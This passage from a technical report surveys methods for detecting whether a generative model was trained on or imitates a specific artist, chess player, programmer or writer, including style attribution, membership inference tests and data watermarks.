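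Their tool, ArtSavant, treats the comparison as an attribution problem. If a classifier can reliably recognise works it hasn't seen before by an artist, that artist has a distinctive style. If it also attributes a set of generated pictures to the artist, the pictures reproduce that style. The reference collection has about 91,000 paintings from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, by 372 artists with at least 100 works each.

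DeepMatch, the more accurate of ArtSavant's two methods, uses CLIP, a network that converts a picture into a list of numbers. A small classifier, trained on the lists for 80% of the paintings and tested on the rest, identified the right artist for 72.8% of single pictures. For a set of pictures, DeepMatch names an artist only if the classifier attributes at least half of them to that artist. This identified 89.3% of the artists.

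If the classifier's mistakes were random, a vote over 20 pictures would identify about 99% of artists. The actual figure is lower because the mistakes cluster on artists who paint like someone else, and collecting more pictures doesn't solve this problem. The style of the Venetian painter Palma il Giovane, for instance, differs only slightly from that of other Italian Renaissance painters.

The other method, TagMatch, names the shared elements so that a judge or jury can inspect them. It tags each picture from a list of 260 terms for features such as medium, colour, brushwork and subject, and looks for combinations that occur in at least three of an artist's works. It then ranks the artists by how rare their shared combinations are. TagMatch ranked the right artist first for 61.6% of the artists and in the top five for 82.5%. The tags are partly a matter of opinion. When three people checked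 each of 1,000 tags, all three agreed only 51% of the time.

Some tags also describe subject matter. For example, Salomon van Ruysdael, a Dutch landscape painter, was the only artist in the collection with the tags "boats", "Dutch influences" and "smooth texture" together. As with text, the expert should give the same subjects to the service and to models that imitate other artists, and should choose subjects the illustrator has never painted.

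### How often prompting reproduces a style

Moayeri and colleagues then prompted three models with the titles of the artists' works and the artists' names. DeepMatch recognised the intended artist in an average of 20.2% of cases, and they concluded that about 20% of the artists were at risk of having their style copied by simple prompting. For sixteen artists, at least three-quarters of the pictures matched. Most of their examples are famous, such as van Gogh and Monet, but they also include the living artists Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka. Using the titles may have raised the rate, since a prompt for Monet's water lilies reproduces his subject as well as his style.

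The 20% figure is out of date because it comes from two early versions of Stable Diffusion and a related model called OpenJourney. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding an artist's name to a prompt often had little or no effect on the later models FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, perhaps because the developers had filtered the training data. Describing the style in the prompt may still work. The figure also doesn't cover fine-tuning, which can teach a model the style of an artist it couldn't imitate before. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a fine-tuned model reproduced Monet's style more faithfully and consistently than an unchanged model that had one of his paintings as a reference.

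### Recovering the artist's name from a picture

Su and colleagues built a benchmark for a related task, identifying the artist named in the prompt from the image alone. It has 1.95 million images and covers 110 artists. They put different artists' names into the same prompts so that the subject would not reveal the artist. Some prompts were simple, such as "a picture of the ocean in the style of" an artist. Others were long prompts from real users, with the original artist's name replaced.

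The three best methods were Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), a prototypical network and an ordinary classifier. CSD is a network trained on about 500,000 real artworks to give similar lists of numbers to pictures in the same style. The prototypical network learns to place generated pictures near the average of the named artist's real works, so it can handle a new artist if someone supplies examples. The classifier can choose only among artists in its training data.

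| Test pictures | CSD | Prototypical network | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, simple prompts, 100 familiar artists | 66% | 75% | 76% |
| SDXL, complex prompts, 100 familiar artists | 30% | 40% | 41% |
| SDXL, simple prompts, 10 new artists | 85% | 76% | not possible |
| SDXL, complex prompts, 10 new artists | 44% | 58% | not possible |
| PixArt-Σ, simple prompts, 100 familiar artists | 38% | 41% | 42% |
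| PixArt-Σ, simple prompts, 10 new artists | 35% | 24% | not possible |

SDXL and PixArt-Σ are image models. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time with 100 artists and 10% with ten, so the higher scores for new artists don't mean they were easier to recognise. CSD carried over best to new artists when the style was obvious. It also did best at recognising new artists' styles in pictures from Midjourney, a commercial model, choosing the right artist from 96 candidates 43% of the time, compared with 17% for the prototypical network.

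None of this carried over well to new image models. Adding pictures from one model to the training or reference set improved accuracy on that model but not on models that hadn't been added. Prompts that named several artists were harder still. Su and colleagues also left out fine-tuned models, so accuracy on clones is unknown.

The choice of reference pictures made a large difference. On simple SDXL prompts, CSD was correct about 66% of the time when it compared the test pictures with other generated pictures, but only 32% when it compared them with the artists' real works. A model's imitations of an artist evidently differ from the artist's own work, so the illustrator's expert should make test clones of her and of similar artists, then compare the service's covers with both the clones' pictures and her originals.

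### Redrawing a picture from its caption

Style comparisons can't show which pictures the model trained on. Membership tests for image models address this, and they rely on the way diffusion models learn. In training, a diffusion model receives a picture $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the picture remains at step $t$. The model also receives the caption $c$ and learns to predict the noise by minimising

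$$\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2.$$

Predicting the noise in a picture is equivalent to predicting the clean picture, because subtracting the noise leaves the clean picture. After training many times on a small set of pictures, the model should reproduce them from their captions more closely than it reproduces other pictures.

Pang and Wang (2025), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Diffusion Models*, turned this into a test that needs only the model's output. The tester generates several images from the picture's caption, converts them and the original into lists of numbers, and averages each image's cosine similarity to the original. As in the test for exact recordings, a classifier trained on scores from a model with known training data then uses this average to predict whether the picture was in the fine-tuning data.

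The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 100 captioned photographs of faces, with 500 passes over the set. The test had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 and caught 53% to 60% of the training pictures at a false positive rate of 1%, a likelihood ratio of 53 to 60. Two earlier tests did no better than guessing on the same pictures. The test became more accurate as training went from 100 passes to 500, and less accurate as the training set grew from 100 pictures to 1,000. Kalu's set had only 32 illustrations, which should make memorisation easier, but the number of passes matters too.

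An artist also won't usually know the captions the developer used. Pang and Wang used a captioning model to write replacements. This worked well after they adapted the model to captions like those in the training data. Without that step, the AUC on faces fell from 0.93 to about 0.6. If the service captioned the illustrator's covers unusually, her expert could easily fail to detect that the model was trained on them.

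Pang and Wang also tried their method on seven style models from Civitai, a site where people share fine-tuned models, and got AUCs between 0.86 and 0.91. These results are weaker evidence of training than they look, because the "member" scores came from comparing pictures generated in a style with works in that style, while the controls were unrelated to the fine-tuning set. A model that had learned van Gogh's style from other paintings might have scored just as well. Two of the seven styles, ukiyo-e and shanshui, belong to traditions rather than individual artists.

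The illustrator's finished but unpublished pictures would be fairer controls, for the same reason as the novelist's ninth novel. The expert would also run the test on the base model, because it may have learned the published covers from the web.

### ArtistAuditor

*ArtistAuditor* (Du, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether a model trained on any of an artist's work. The auditor doesn't need to know which pictures the developer used. A standard vision network extracts features from several of its layers, ranging from edges and textures to larger shapes. The auditor trains a separate scoring network for each artist, with a target of +1 for that artist's works and −1 for other people's.

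Generated pictures are never quite like the originals, which could make the scoring network reject a real clone. The auditor therefore has the suspect model redraw some famous paintings and trains the scoring network to give each original and its redrawn version similar scores. Finally, the suspect model generates 20 pictures from captions of the artist's works, with the artist's name included. The auditor flags the model if the average score $\bar c$ is above zero. A stricter version uses a t-test, which flags the model only if

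$$t=\frac{\bar c}{s/\sqrt n}$$

is large enough, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $n$ is the number of pictures. This makes it harder for a few extreme scores to decide the result.

Du and colleagues used two collections of artworks. One came from WikiArt and covered 50 artists, and the other, Artist-30, covered 30 and was meant to represent less famous artists. For each experiment, they took half the artists in a collection and fine-tuned a model on 20 works by each, then used the remaining artists as innocent cases.

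| Artists and model | AUC | FPR, average above zero | FPR, t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiArt, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.967 | 17.6% | 9.6% |
| WikiArt, SDXL | 0.937 | 25.6% | 18.4% |
| WikiArt, Kandinsky | 0.973 | 7.2% | 0% |
| Artist-30, Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.992 | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Artist-30, SDXL | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |
| Artist-30, Kandinsky | 0.998 | 13.3% | 5.3% |

The AUCs are high, but the false positive rates vary too much for a single flag to decide a case. For WikiArt artists on SDXL, the false positive rate is 25.6% and the accuracy Du and colleagues report implies a true positive rate of about 96%, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of less than 4.

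In another experiment on Artist-30, the auditor and the developer had no pictures in common, as might happen in a real dispute. False positives almost disappeared, but so did many correct flags. The reported accuracy implies that the averaging version correctly flagged about 45% of the artists whose work was used for training on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, and 83% on Kandinsky. Each run included only fifteen artists whose work wasn't used, too few to establish a low false positive rate.

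The audit also depends on the artist's name, which appeared in both the training captions and the auditor's prompts. If a service sells the style under an invented name, prompts with the real name might not produce it. Heavy JPEG compression also weakened the test, lowering the AUC on Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 0.992 to 0.921, but training the scoring network on similarly altered images raised it to 0.980.

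ArtistAuditor still infers training from style. The models used to measure its false positives were trained on other artists in the collection, not on deliberate imitations of the target, so the published rates don't apply to a model trained on the illustrator's imitators. Because audits after training give such limited evidence about whether a collection was used, *SpectralCanary* (2026) proposes marking pictures before release.

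### Followers, several styles and familiar artists

Followers' work has to be removed from an artist's reference collection before anyone tests a model. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (2026), a critique of relying on raw CSD similarity, the researchers used a language model to separate each master's own works from those of the workshop, the school, later copyists and imitators. They also removed photographs of painters, framed museum displays and scans of book covers, which would otherwise have counted as examples of an artist's style. If an expert leaves a follower's work in the illustrator's reference set, a model trained on that follower will look like a clone of the illustrator.

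Commercial illustrators may also share a client's house style. Mengert told Baio that Kalu's training pictures included work she had done for Disney and Penguin Random House. Models fine-tuned on Disney films were popular on Reddit in the same weeks, and their output might share features with her work. For a fair comparison, the expert would include models trained on the client's other illustrators.

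An artist with several styles creates the opposite problem. Suppose our illustrator made ink drawings for ten years before she turned to gouache. The average of all her work may fall between the two styles and resemble neither, so the test could miss a model trained only on the drawings. The expert can keep a separate reference set for each period, but has to define the periods before seeing the service's covers.

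Finally, the base model may already be able to imitate the artist. Du and colleagues suspect that this explains their worst AUC, because SDXL's original training data may have included some of the WikiArt paintings. A close imitation of Jacek Yerka is poor evidence of fine-tuning if the base model could already produce one from his name. A close imitation of Mengert would have been better evidence, because Stable Diffusion at the time could imitate only artists who were well represented in its training data.

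The expert can check whether the base model already produces the illustrator's style by giving it the same prompts. With newer models, prompts that only name her are not enough, because a model such as FLUX.1 may ignore her name but still come close to her style when given a detailed description of it. Fine-tuning on other artists might also bring out a style the base model had learned, as training on Murakami brought out other novelists' text. None of these image studies tested this, so the expert would also need a blind model, which is fine-tuned on comparable illustrators but not on her work.

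## Recognising a person's skill in chess moves and program code

Skill is harder to trace to one person than style, because skilled people tend to make the same decisions. Almost every strong player will find a move that wins a chess game at once, and so will almost any engine, regardless of whose games it trained on. *A Methodology for Learning Players' Styles from Game Records* (2009) noted that top grandmasters and strong engines often choose the same moves. People are easier to recognise by their habits, mistakes and choices between roughly equal options.

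Most of the research is on chess, because online sites publish complete records of billions of games. Suppose a chess site offers a sparring engine under an invented name, and a well-known coach's pupils think it plays like her. The developer could have trained it on the 20,000 games she has played on a public site.

### Fine-tuning a model on one player

McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, fine-tuned a separate model for each of 400 amateurs who had played at least 20,000 games on the website Lichess. The base model, Maia, predicts the move a typical human of a given playing strength will make. They trained each model on 80% of the player's games. On games held back from training, it predicted the player's moves correctly 4 to 5 percentage points more often than the best-suited version of Maia, which was right a little over half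 the time.

These gains required many games from each player. For players with 40,000 games, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 52.8% to 58.0%. For players with only 1,000 games, it lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 49.7%, probably because the model fitted those few games too closely.

The researchers then ran all 400 models on a sample of each player's games and chose the model with the most correct predictions. The table shows the share of players this method identified correctly. A ply is one move by one side, so each side has made fifteen moves by the end of ply 30.

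| Games in the sample | All moves | After ply 10 | After ply 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86% | 47% | 11% |
| 30 | 94% | 81% | 26% |
| 100 | 98% | 95% | 55% |

Random guessing would identify the right player 0.25% of the time. A classifier that used only how much each move worsened the player's position never exceeded 1.4% accuracy, so how well people play is of very little use in identifying them.

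A few percentage points are enough because they add up over many games. Suppose the right model predicts 55% of a player's moves and a wrong one 50%. In one game of 35 moves, the right model gets fewer than two extra moves correct, which could easily be luck. Over 100 games it gets 175 extra moves correct, and chance typically shifts each model's total by only about 30.

Mistakes were especially informative. Accuracy was 98.9% when the researchers used only blunders (moves that cut the player's chance of winning by more than 10%) and 98.3% when they used all moves. That difference amounts to two or three players, but blunders made up only about a third of the moves.

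### Openings and playing strength

Training a model for every candidate takes a lot of computation. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead adapted a method from speaker recognition. Their network turns each game into a list of 512 numbers and averages the lists for a player's games, much as a voice system averages several recordings. It then compares 100 games by an unknown player with 100 known games by each candidate. The baseline counts which moves the player made in five consecutive turns.

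| Games used | Candidates | Baseline | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole games | 2,844 | 93% | 98% |
| From move 15 | 2,844 | 24% | 86% |
| From move 15 | 41,184 | 8% | 54% |
| From move 15, high-ranked players | 2,157 | 4% | 31% |

The baseline does well on whole games because players memorise openings and repeat them. Openings are therefore poor evidence of cloning, since the site could copy the coach's favourites from her public games into an ordinary engine without training anything. Chess.com's personalised bots and the app Play Magnus both imitate named players using undisclosed methods, and McIlroy-Young and colleagues report that they are thought to be little more than weakened versions of existing engines.

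A developer could also disguise a clone by changing its openings. When the researchers split a player's games as White by whether the first move was with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two sets differed on average as much as the games of two different players.

The 31% for high-ranked players fits the idea that good decisions converge, but it could also have arisen because the network had trained only on amateurs, or because the high-ranked players' games tended to be faster and came partly from another website. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) offers cleaner evidence from club players. Adding the player's identity to a model's input improved its predictions by 1.39% for players rated 1000 to 1250 and by only 0.28% for those rated 2250 to 2500. The gain rose again to between 1.1% and 1.5% at grandmaster level, but Carlson attributes part of that to differences in strength that the base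 model had not captured.

### Testing a suspect engine

The same comparison can test whether an engine is a clone. The coach's expert takes positions from her games and from those of comparable players, leaving out the openings and using only games played after the engine's release. The expert sets up each position, records the engine's move and counts how often it matches the move the player made.

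Some players are more predictable than others, so the expert also needs a reference model. *Chessformer* (2026) describes one candidate, Maia-3, a general predictor of human moves. Suppose the results are as follows (the figures are invented).

| Player | Moves the suspect engine matches | Moves the reference model matches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coach | 56% | 52% | +4 |
| Player A | 57% | 58% | −1 |
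| Player B | 50% | 52% | −2 |
| Player C | 52% | 53% | −1 |

The coach is the only player whose moves the engine predicts better than the reference model does. The engine's raw match rate is highest for player A, but that is because A's moves are easy to predict. The negative differences for the other players also fit a clone, because McIlroy-Young and colleagues' fine-tuned models were worse than Maia at predicting anyone except the player they were tuned on. With 3,500 positions per player, chance would typically shift each match rate by less than one percentage point.

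A real test would need many more controls, all rated about the same as the coach. They should include her pupils, since a model trained on a pupil's games might predict her moves too. The expert can check whether the engine was trained on her own games by comparing its results on her old public games with those on her private ones, as with the novelist's published and unpublished books.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind on an engine of unknown origin. The closest experiment is *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026), which modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Each player's model was a short list of numbers that adjusted a shared base model. Hanna trained that base from scratch because the public versions might already have learned from these players' games. The coach's expert would have the same worry about Maia-3.

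With both of the main methods Hanna tried, each player's own model gave the highest probability to that player's held-out moves, but the margins were tiny. With one method, the right model's average advantage over the wrong ones was 0.0044 in log-probability per move. Over a 40-move game, that makes the player's moves only about 1.2 times as probable under the right model, so an expert would need many games to match a model to its player.

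If the site lets users play against the engine but not set up positions, the expert can only study the games it plays. Hanna had the models play each other and compared the results with real games between the same people, which had been kept out of training. With one method, the correct matching of the eight models to the eight players fit the players' real openings best out of 40,320 possible matchings, but it ranked only 8,096th on wins, draws and losses. The openings may therefore be the most useful evidence in the engine's games, but they are also the easiest thing to copy without training.

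A developer could defeat the match test by adding search, in which the engine looks several moves ahead before choosing. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) modelled 16 leading players of the twentieth century. Fine-tuning raised the average match rate only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and adding search lowered it to 26.3%.

They proposed comparing the overall distribution of moves instead. Their measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

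$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and can't exceed 1. Two sets of games by the same player were never more than 0.069 apart, and sets by different players were always at least 0.101 apart.

The fine-tuned models, however, were on average 0.141 from the players they imitated. A threshold halfway between the two human figures, at 0.085, would have missed all sixteen models. Search reduced the average to 0.101, though Sogliuzzo and colleagues warn that this may be partly because it smooths the distribution. As with prose, the expert has to set the threshold using known clones.

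### Cloning from a few games

Newer methods need far less data. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, first trained a model on many players with long records. To imitate a new player, their system, Maia4All, blends the most similar of those players and adjusts the blend to the new player's games. With about 20 games, it raised accuracy from 51.5% to 53.2%. McIlroy-Young and colleagues' method had needed about 5,000 games to improve on Maia at all. So a site accused of cloning an amateur can no longer argue that she has played too few games to be cloned.

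One model can also imitate thousands of individual players. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) gave each of 47,864 chess players a "style vector" of 256 numbers, which determines how the model combines a shared set of LoRA adapters. To identify a player from 100 games, they fitted a new vector to those games and found the closest stored vector, which belonged to the right player 94.4% of the time. The method also identified players of Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football, with 86.7% accuracy among 2,000 candidates.

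Averaging two players' vectors gave almost the same result as training a new vector on both players' games. The chess site could therefore sell a blend of the coach and another player. The blend would presumably match each player less closely than a clone of that player would.

### Recognising programmers

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a coding assistant on the work of a contractor who has left. Experts can look for her habits with code stylometry, which identifies programmers by how they write code. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) describes early methods as measuring things such as indentation, keyword frequencies and features of the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of a program fit together. Two functions that work equally well can have different trees. One programmer might check for bad input at the start of a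 function and return early if there is any, while another puts the whole body of the function inside an "if" statement.

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, used machine learning to identify who wrote programs in C and C++. The programs were entries to Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so subject matter couldn't reveal who wrote them. InfoconDB's *De-anonymizing Programmers*, a listing for a later conference talk, reports 94% accuracy among 1,600 programmers with nine samples each, 14,400 in total.

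Some of these habits survive when a compiler turns source code into a program a computer can run. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan et al., 2015) reported identifying the programmer from the compiled program with up to 96% accuracy among 100 candidates and 83% among 600.

These figures overstate what an expert could do with the assistant. Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) explains that the source-code results assume a closed world, in which the true author is always among the candidates. *Stylometric Defenses* reports that accuracy also drops sharply on fragments from real projects, and that edits that don't change what a program does can make attribution fail. A coding assistant mostly produces fragments, which its users then edit.

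Many companies also run formatting tools that standardise spacing and line breaks. These remove layout habits but leave the syntax tree mostly unchanged. Compilation discards layout and comments, so the results on compiled programs suggest that a formatter wouldn't hide the contractor's identity, though they don't show how much it would reduce accuracy.

AI-written code is probably a bigger problem. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) covers methods for identifying which model wrote a piece of code. These methods can work only if each model's code has recognisable patterns. If the contractor used an assistant, some of the patterns in her files may come from that assistant, and any product built on the same model could appear to match her. Her expert should therefore use code she wrote without AI, and compare it with code by teammates who followed the same style guide.

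All these code studies try to identify the human or the general model that wrote a piece of code. None of them fine-tuned a model on one programmer's work and tested whether an expert could recognise that programmer in the output, so the error rate of such a test is unknown.

### Mimetic models and experts' work

In *Mimetic Models* (2022), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues consider how such models could affect the people they imitate. A mimetic model is much the same as a person clone, with the emphasis on what the person would do in new situations. They distinguish the imitated person, whom they call the target, from the model's creator, the operator who uses it and anyone who interacts with it.

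The person a model imitates can lose work. In one hypothetical case, a tutoring company uses a model of its most popular tutor while he is ill, finds that customers are just as happy, and wonders whether it still needs him. Chess champions have charged up to tens of thousands of dollars for a single game, and a good imitation could reduce what people will pay. The model's mistakes can also damage the person's reputation, especially if the model is usually accurate, because people will then take the mistakes for the person's own. In chess, opponents could practise against the model and find weaknesses that the person doesn't know about.

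Whether the model trained on the coach's games doesn't matter for most of these harms, but it does matter for a complaint that the site used her games without consent or payment.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues also cite real projects, including e-sports avatars trained to play like particular athletes and early research on matching individual doctors' diagnoses. But none of the studies discussed here tests whether an outsider could recognise a model built from an employee's or expert's work.

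The chess results suggest looking at cases where a person's decisions differ from those of their peers. If a hospital's diagnostic system agrees with one radiologist on 97 of 100 scans, that may only mean that both are usually right. But if her colleagues disagreed with her on ten of those scans, and the system matched her diagnosis on nine of the ten, including four where she was wrong, competence alone would be a poor explanation. An expert examining the system would still have to check whether she trained at the same hospital as the doctors whose diagnoses it did learn from, because they may have taught her the same mistakes.

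## Tracing the training data through planted marks and records

With the tests described so far, the expert has to find fair controls after a dispute has begun. For unpublished work, such as the ninth novel, the novelist can settle the controls in advance by planting a mark. Her eight published novels carry no mark, so the company's own records are likely to be the best evidence for them.

### One number out of a thousand

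Suppose the novelist puts a fishing boat in the ninth novel and picks the number on its bow at random from 000 to 999. She gets 417 and publishes the book. Her expert later gives the service's model the sentence up to the number and measures the probability of each of the 1,000 possible numbers. If 417 is the most probable, the same kind of rank test as the one with 100 authors gives $p=1/1000=0.001$. If 417 ranks third, $p$ is 0.003.

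The 999 unused sentences are the controls, and they match the published one in author, subject, style and date. The model may assign a higher probability to some numbers, such as 007, but the chance that she drew the number it ranks highest is still one in 1,000. The random draw meets the condition that Zhang, Das and colleagues set for a guaranteed error rate, so the expert doesn't need to know what else is in the training data or how the company trained the model.

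If reviewers quoted the boat number, the model could have learned it from the reviews instead of the book, so the novelist should mark a detail that no reviewer would mention. She should also deposit the list of variants and the result of the draw with a lawyer before publication, so that nobody can accuse her of picking the number after looking at the model.

A model might train on the book without memorizing one particular number. The novelist could therefore find forty sentences that have two equally good wordings and toss a coin to choose which wording of each to publish. A model that never trained on the book would favor the published wording in about twenty of the sentences, and the chance of it doing so in thirty or more is about 0.001.

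As with the earlier training tests, the expert also has to check the base model if it came out after the novel.

### Copyright traps and random strings

Mapmakers have long added fake streets to their maps so that a rival who copies the map also copies the fakes. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tried the same idea on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted a different machine-written passage into each of several thousand out-of-copyright books, which made up a tiny part of the model's three trillion training tokens.

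The traps worked only when they were long and repeated very often. A 100-token trap repeated 1,000 times in its book gave an AUC of 0.748. With 100 repetitions, the AUC fell to 0.639, and a 25-token trap repeated 1,000 times reached only 0.557. The successful traps added 100,000 tokens to a book, roughly doubling the length of an average book in the collection. No novelist could publish a book with that much added text, but a news site could hide it in its web pages. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common web crawler collects such hidden text.

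Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, add the random draw. The owner puts a randomly drawn string of characters in every document and later compares the model's loss on that string with its loss on other random strings. For evidence from a large model, they used BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model with mostly public training data. That data contains many hashes, which are long, random-looking codes calculated from files. The loss comparison reliably detected hashes that occurred at least 90 times in the data. One 128-character hash stood out strongly after 12 occurrences, because averaging over a longer string leaves less noise.

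Wei and colleagues also tested a mark that readers can't see. It uses a random seed to select some letters and replaces them with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а" for the Latin "a". But a reader who searches a marked e-book for an altered word may not find it.

These experiments put marks into a model's original training data, where one person's work is a minute share. The novelist's books could make up nearly all of a clone's fine-tuning set, and the developer may train on them several times. A mark should then need far fewer repetitions, but neither study tested this.

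If the service returns only text, the expert can ask it questions. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) proposes planting invented facts in natural prose and later testing whether the model can recall them. A novel is already full of invented facts, so the novelist only has to choose a few minor ones at random. If she draws a dog's name and a ferry's name from lists of 50 each, a model that was never trained on the book has a 1 in 2,500 chance of giving both correctly. A wrong answer would be only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the book, because a model can learn her style without learning the dog's name.

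### Phrases that recur in a person's work

Kandpal and colleagues tested a simpler mark, a phrase that recurs throughout one person's work. They created 180 artificial users from real Reddit commenters and news sites by copying a phrase from one of each user's documents into all of that user's others. They then fine-tuned a small model on a collection that included these users' documents and ran the user inference test.

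A shared phrase of 10 tokens raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65 on Reddit, and one of 5 tokens raised it from 0.63 to 0.69 on news. With a 10-token phrase on news, the AUC was 0.77 when a user had 100 documents in the training set but close to 0.5 when the user had five. The marked documents didn't cause unusually large changes to the weights during training, so a developer couldn't easily filter them out by looking for such changes.

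These gains are modest. The test also has no guaranteed false positive rate, because Kandpal and colleagues didn't compare each phrase with equally likely alternatives.

### Rewriting a text so that training leaves a signal

A watermark can also run through the whole text. In the most common scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words at each position, depending on the preceding words. A language model then rewrites the text with a preference for green words. A model trained on the result picks up a little of that preference, which anyone with the key can test for. Suppose 10,000 tokens of the service's output contain 5,200 green ones. An unmarked model should produce about 5,000, and chance typically shifts the count by 50. If the tokens were independent, an excess of at least 200 would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

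In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) make several watermarked rewrites of each text, each with a different key. The owner publishes one and keeps the others private. If the published versions are consistently more predictable to the suspect model than the private ones, the model was probably trained on them. The researchers marked 44 newsletter posts, about 95,000 tokens, and mixed them into more than three billion tokens of other text. For a one-billion-parameter model trained on the mixture, the test gave a $p$-value of 0.0024. For similar posts that the model hadn't been trained on, it gave 0.73.

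*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test that needs only the model's output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues rewrote four collections of questions and answers with a watermark made by Google DeepMind and fine-tuned three small models on them with LoRA. The test then scored only the words that were hardest for another model to predict, because a watermark has most influence where several words would fit. It detected the watermark in all twelve combinations of model and collection, though two were borderline. In further experiments, marking half the texts was enough for detection, and one watermark remained detectable after later training on 2.9 million unmarked examples. Collections marked with different keys could still be told apart after a model was trained on both. A publisher could therefore mark the e-book and the review copies of a book with different keys to learn which edition a company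 had copied.

Some of the $p$-values in that study are below $10^{-80}$, but courts should not take them literally because the calculation is based on the assumption that the scored words behave like independent coin tosses. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) repeated the test on three collections of exam questions and detected the watermark in only 36 of 60 runs. They also found that Rastogi and colleagues' test could exceed its stated false positive rate on models that had never trained on the marked text.

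Their own method might suit a writer better. It randomly draws 250 pairs of ordinary words, such as "below" and "prevent", and makes small edits so that the two words in each pair appear in the same text more often. After fine-tuning, the model writes 20,000 texts, and the test checks whether the secret pairs appear together more often than other pairs do. It detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs, at a threshold where chance would produce about three detections. It also worked when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning tokens. As with the boat number, the random draw guarantees the false positive rate.

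Novelists might not accept these changes to their prose. Rastogi and colleagues asked researchers to judge watermarked rewrites of their own abstracts. Of the 40 rewrites, the researchers found 28 acceptable or better and wanted changes to the other 12. Novelists are probably fussier about their sentences than computer scientists are about their abstracts. A novelist could make the small word-pair edits herself, but nobody has tested them on fiction.

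Watermarks are also less sensitive than tests that use the model's probabilities directly. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2026) compared a watermark test with a plain loss test by fine-tuning a small model on groups of documents about invented events. For groups of roughly 94 documents that the model saw about once, the watermark test had an AUC of 0.57 and the loss test 0.98. After about sixteen passes, both were essentially perfect. However, the loss test relies on comparing models or texts whose history is known, which a real claimant may not have. The watermark test can give a $p$-value without them.

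Kirchenbauer and colleagues also found that one of their keys gave high readings even on models that had never trained on marked text, apparently because of how it interacted with the particular documents and base model. They suggest that owners may need to look for "quiet" keys, which means testing a key on clean models before publishing anything with it.

### Marks in pictures and recordings

An artist can hide a watermark in the pixels of a picture. In *Steal My Artworks for Fine-tuning?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2023) embedded a 32-bit code in about 50 pictures by each of 17 artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the marked works and tried to read the code from the pictures it generated. On average they recovered 19.5 bits correctly, compared with 14.0 when the model had trained on unmarked works.

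The difference is clearer across many pictures. More than 60% of the code was correct in 891 of 1,000 pictures from models trained on marked works, but in only 4 of 1,000 from the others. One picture above that threshold therefore has a likelihood ratio of more than 200. The ratios for several pictures from the same model can't simply be multiplied, because a quirk of that model could affect them all. The average for the other models is also below the 16 bits expected from guessing, so the reading software is evidently biased towards some codes. An illustrator who chooses her code at random can allow for this bias by comparing how well her code matches with how well thousands of other codes she might have chosen match.

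Tools such as Glaze, from the University of Chicago, and StyleProtect, by Tang, Krinsky and Bharati, protect pictures by altering their pixels so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style or learns it badly. A watermark, by contrast, makes the imitation traceable without making it worse. If the protective change fails, the artist has no mark to prove where the clone came from.

Recordings have been studied less, and Rastogi and colleagues leave speech to future work. A narrator could still use the coin toss by recording two equally good takes of each of forty sentences, publishing one of each pair at random and keeping the other unpublished. Her expert would then apply Cai and colleagues' test for exact recordings and count how often the suspect model's reading is closer to the published take. As with the forty pairs of wordings, thirty or more out of forty would give a $p$ of about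 0.001. The calculation is valid, but it is an open question whether a cloned voice retains enough of a particular take for the test to work.

### How marks get lost

How well a mark survives depends on how the developer prepares the data. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought e-books and converted them to plain text, so a trap hidden in the author's website would not have reached their training set. A boat number or a choice of wording would have survived the conversion. Lookalike letters disappear if the developer standardises the characters or scans a printed copy.

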